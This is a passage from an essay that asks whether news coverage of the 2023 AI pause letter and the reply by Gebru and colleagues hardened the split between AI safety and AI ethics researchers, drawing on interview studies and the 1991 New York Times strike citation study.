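| Who should decide AI's future? | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not them, and not academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money; the people AI affects should have a say |
| How capable is AI? | Becoming competitive with humans, and beyond anyone's reliable control | Much less capable than the hype suggests |
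| What is most urgent? | Stopping a race to build ever more powerful systems | Stopping companies from exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power |
| How should society respond? | Pause, then adapt to the disruption | Make companies build machines that suit people |

The two groups agreed on labelling and nearly agreed on liability. A legislature could have passed measures on both without deciding whether machines will ever threaten humanity.

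Their deepest disagreement was about what AI is. Gebru and her co-authors thought that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software instead of its makers for harm. They also disagreed with the letter's supporters about values, calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology". Even the letter's list of technologies that society had paused offended them, because it described the effects of eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic".

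Some of the reply was unfair. It accused the letter of addressing none of AI's ongoing harms, including the flood of synthetic media. But the letter had raised the problem of propaganda and proposed watermarks, which the reply endorsed in the same paragraph. The criticism was fairer about exploited workers and the use of people's data, which the letter didn't mention.

The complaint about the citation was stronger. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That sentence was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, which Gebru and her co-authors considered imaginary. The citation therefore misrepresented them even by Tegmark's standard, and no journalist caused that.

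### What the headlines added

Other headlines were harsher than Reuters'. Fox Business ran *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* and added the word "Fearmongering". PC Gamer wrote in its headline that the Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development was "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites".

The hostility came from the researchers themselves. They used the word "fearmongering," and Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" on Twitter. But the headlines left out that the researchers also supported some recommendations. Fox Business quoted the sentence that begins with those recommendations near the top of its article, so readers had to go past the headline to see it.

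The headlines also made the dispute seem to be about Elon Musk, who was one of more than 1,800 signatories by the day of the reply. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Reuters later corrected its article, which had called Musk's foundation the institute's primary donor rather than a major one.

A more important omission was that not all the cited researchers objected. Stuart Russell and Tegmark were both cited and signed the letter. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters he stood by its contents. Signatories from outside AI safety included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Raja Chatila, whose field is the ethics of AI and robotics. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 for bridging the two communities, also signed.

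Reuters did interview one person who fitted neither camp. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected to how the letter used her paper on how existing AI systems contribute to existential risk. She had argued that these systems could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Her research concerned both extinction and present technology, but Reuters put her comments under the subheading "Risks now".

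This case only partly supports the first step. Reporters did emphasise the disagreement, but it was real, and they also quoted people who complicated it. Nobody seems to have counted, even in the large content analyses, how often stories about AI risk pair a safety researcher with an ethicist.

### Learning about colleagues from the news

Gebru and her co-authors quoted the letter directly and objected to particular phrases, so they did not depend on newspapers to learn about it. The second step is about everyone else, such as a fairness researcher who never read the letter or a safety researcher who never read the reply.

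In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). All of them thought polarised stories about AI were unhelpful, and they nearly always blamed the media, science fiction writers or large technology companies. One scientist called stories about job losses and human extinction "very annoying if you work in the field".

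They complained that coverage was polarised because it presented AI either as a threat or as a cure for the world's problems, with little in between, which is different from the two-camp story. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting the post and managing farms, although some admitted that these would be boring. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that discussion of it drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from more diverse voices. Many researchers therefore already held a version of the distraction hypothesis nearly three years before the pause letter.

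Chubb and colleagues asked people to describe the commonly told stories about AI, which invited them to name stereotypes. They did not examine any coverage. Researchers can also be annoyed by the news without believing what it says about other researchers. One participant in the humanities formed an opinion of the other side's arguments about superintelligence by reading the books of Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, which the participant thought contained "wonderful stories" but did not necessarily identify the greatest risk.

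Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 people, most of whom build, sell or manage AI systems. They found the interviewees through LinkedIn events and interviewed 13 of them in both 2021 and 2023, for a total of 57 interviews.

When these professionals discussed the morality of AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, but not both, and this was the main division among them. Those who worried mentioned racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies, and the interviews do not show them setting these concerns against the risk of extinction. One professional, whom the researchers call Sergio, said that on hearing words like "catastrophic" he would "switch off completely". If many people react like this, alarming coverage could leave them knowing less about AI safety than calmer coverage would.

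An episode from the interviews suggests that some disagreements can occur with little influence from the press. Paul had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. Its members could not agree on whom to hold responsible for what an AI system does, and they eventually gave up without setting any standard. Journalists had no obvious part in this, though members may have brought in ideas from the news.

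Researchers may also learn more about one another from social media than from newspapers. Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and roughly 1.4 million Twitter posts. The newspaper articles focused relatively more on products such as smart home devices, while the Twitter posts focused more on social issues such as European law. Anthis and colleagues caution that their methods cannot support strong causal claims, so the study cannot show whether either source changed anyone's opinion of other researchers.

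### The New York Times strike

The best evidence that the press affects researchers comes from medicine. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego asked whether scientists cite a paper more often because a newspaper has covered it. They took *New England Journal of Medicine* articles from 1979 that the *New York Times* had covered and compared each with articles of the same type, from the same issue, that the *Times* had not covered.

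UCSD (1991) announced that the publicised articles received 73% more scientific citations in the first year than the ignored ones. The publicised articles stayed ahead in each of the ten years that Phillips and his colleagues checked.

Phillips used a 1978 strike at the *Times* to test whether coverage itself increased citations or reporters had chosen the best articles, which scientists would have cited anyway. For 12 weeks the newspaper prepared a reduced edition for the record but did not sell it, so its journalists kept selecting medical articles but the public did not see the stories. Articles selected during the strike received no more citations than articles the journalists had passed over. If the journalists were just good judges of research, the articles they chose during the strike should have been cited more too.

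Dunwoody reports in *Research on Reporting* that the difference remained when Phillips and his colleagues reduced the influence of articles with unusually many or few citations. It grew to 92.7% when they counted only citations in five leading journals, so the extra attention did not come from obscure publications. Dunwoody also recalls that the *Times* reported on a conference paper by the sociologist Laurel Richardson Walum in the 1970s. Walum then received more requests for information from fellow sociologists than from journalists, although she did not consider the work her most important.

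The university overstated the result when it said that the strike comparison "disproves" the idea that reporters merely spot good research. A 12-week strike produces few articles to compare, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. *How open science helps researchers succeed* calls the study small and the evidence for the effect tentative. *How do the media report cancer research?*, which examined BBC reporting, explains that the study is difficult to repeat because without a strike nobody can see how scientists would have treated the same papers if the public had never heard of them.

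Larger studies since then have been less conclusive. Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl (2023), in *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals*, looked at 983 papers that received wide international coverage. In 59% of cases, journals published more on the same topic in the following two years than in the previous two, after allowing for growth in scientific publishing. They could not tell whether publicity had encouraged the extra research or whether journalists and scientists had independently noticed the same important topics. They also relied on software to match papers by topic, and when they checked its matches for two of the 983 papers by hand, only about half were on the right topic.

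Experiments with social media have found smaller effects. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, randomly chose 110 papers for scientists with large followings to tweet about, and compared them with 440 others. People downloaded the promoted papers about four times as often on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the promoted papers had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found no increase in citations among 177 papers.

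A campaign to promote 24 papers in the headache journal *Cephalalgia* was more like newspaper coverage because it included press releases and news outlets. According to Branch and colleagues, the promoted papers received between 11% and 19% more citations than 24 others. These figures are all well below 73%, and the 11% difference was not statistically significant.

### What carries over to AI

In 1979, doctors could read about a study in the *Times* before their copy of the journal arrived, and some didn't regularly read the journal at all. Machine-learning researchers today can read a new paper online as soon as it appears and discuss it on social media within the hour, so most probably learn little from newspapers about work in their own specialty.

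If the effect Phillips found survives anywhere in AI, it is likely to be when ethics and safety researchers read news about each other's field. An AI ethicist who does not follow the forums where safety researchers post their work is in much the same position as a doctor who did not subscribe to the journal. Most papers in each field do not discuss the other's ideas, so apart from news stories, researchers have few ways to form an impression of the other field.

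But Phillips measured attention to papers, not hostility between researchers. A scientist may cite a paper to praise or attack it, and the *Times* was reporting medical findings, not quarrels between doctors. Phillips also left open whether the press distorts what reaches scientists. His study gives good reason to think that publicity can affect which work researchers notice, but it doesn't show that a story about two camps makes them distrust one another. Publicity could even help reconcile the two fields if newspapers covered research that combined them.

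A study of AI coverage could apply the logic of the strike, because editors sometimes drop finished articles when bigger news breaks. Suppose researchers found a hundred articles that each presented two named scientists as rivals, half of them published and half dropped. If the pairs in the published articles then cited each other less, or more critically, than the pairs in the dropped ones, publication itself would be a likely cause. Persuading newspapers to share articles they never printed would be difficult.

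### Public replies and hardened positions

Favorable coverage of the pause letter helped provoke the reply to it. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed the letter and by the "positive media coverage" it had received. After their reply, the next headlines were about the conflict between the two groups.

Media attention can itself cause resentment. Bristow and colleagues report that some members of the AI safety community gloated over the coverage their ideas received, while researchers who had spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled to be heard. This resentment could persist even if every article were accurate and quoted people from both fields, because it is about who gets covered.

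Bristow and colleagues also collected insults from both sides. Some people in AI safety had dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues", and some in AI ethics had called language models "spicy autocorrect". Such remarks are easy to quote and hard to take back, but it is unclear whether they changed anyone's position. Gebru and her co-authors had already set out many of their views in 2021, and nobody measured how strongly they or the signatories held their opinions before and after the exchange.

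The Future of Life Institute's later campaigns don't suggest that its position simply hardened. In October 2023, according to its *FLI Open Letters*, it joined Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, in calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Two years later it returned to the most advanced systems with a statement on superintelligence, which the AI Safety Newsletter reports had more than 50,000 signatories. It could evidently campaign on present harms without giving up its main concern. However, one organisation's letters are little evidence of how individual researchers get on with each other.

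### Funders, officials and newcomers

There is even less evidence for the last two steps. Bristow and colleagues report AI ethicists' complaint that the AI safety community has framed prominent government responses to AI around its own concerns. The emphasis on extinction at the 2023 British summit is consistent with this. But the organisers could have taken their priorities from advisers, companies or their own reading, and the complaint comes from one side of a dispute over resources.

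The pause letter called on governments to provide "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", so at least one request to divide money by field came directly from campaigners. The reply called for transparency laws and did not mention research funding. An official could have granted both requests. To test whether officials took the two labels from the news, researchers could compare calls for grant applications from before and after March 2023 and check whether "safety" and "ethics" became separate programmes more often in countries where the dispute received heavy coverage.

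The complaint that AI safety is better at recruiting students is mainly about organised groups and fellowships, which can recruit without press coverage. Stories may still influence students before they meet anyone in either field. A scientist whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed wondered how people would think about AI if the first AI character they met had been the gentle robot WALL-E instead of the Terminator. Nobody appears to have asked new doctoral students what they had read about the two communities before choosing a supervisor.

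News coverage of extinction risk may also lead students to work for AI companies instead of joining AI safety or AI ethics, an outcome neither community intended. Anthis and colleagues describe how a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate the industry" can lose its second half as people repeat it. The first half alone may excite investors and engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.
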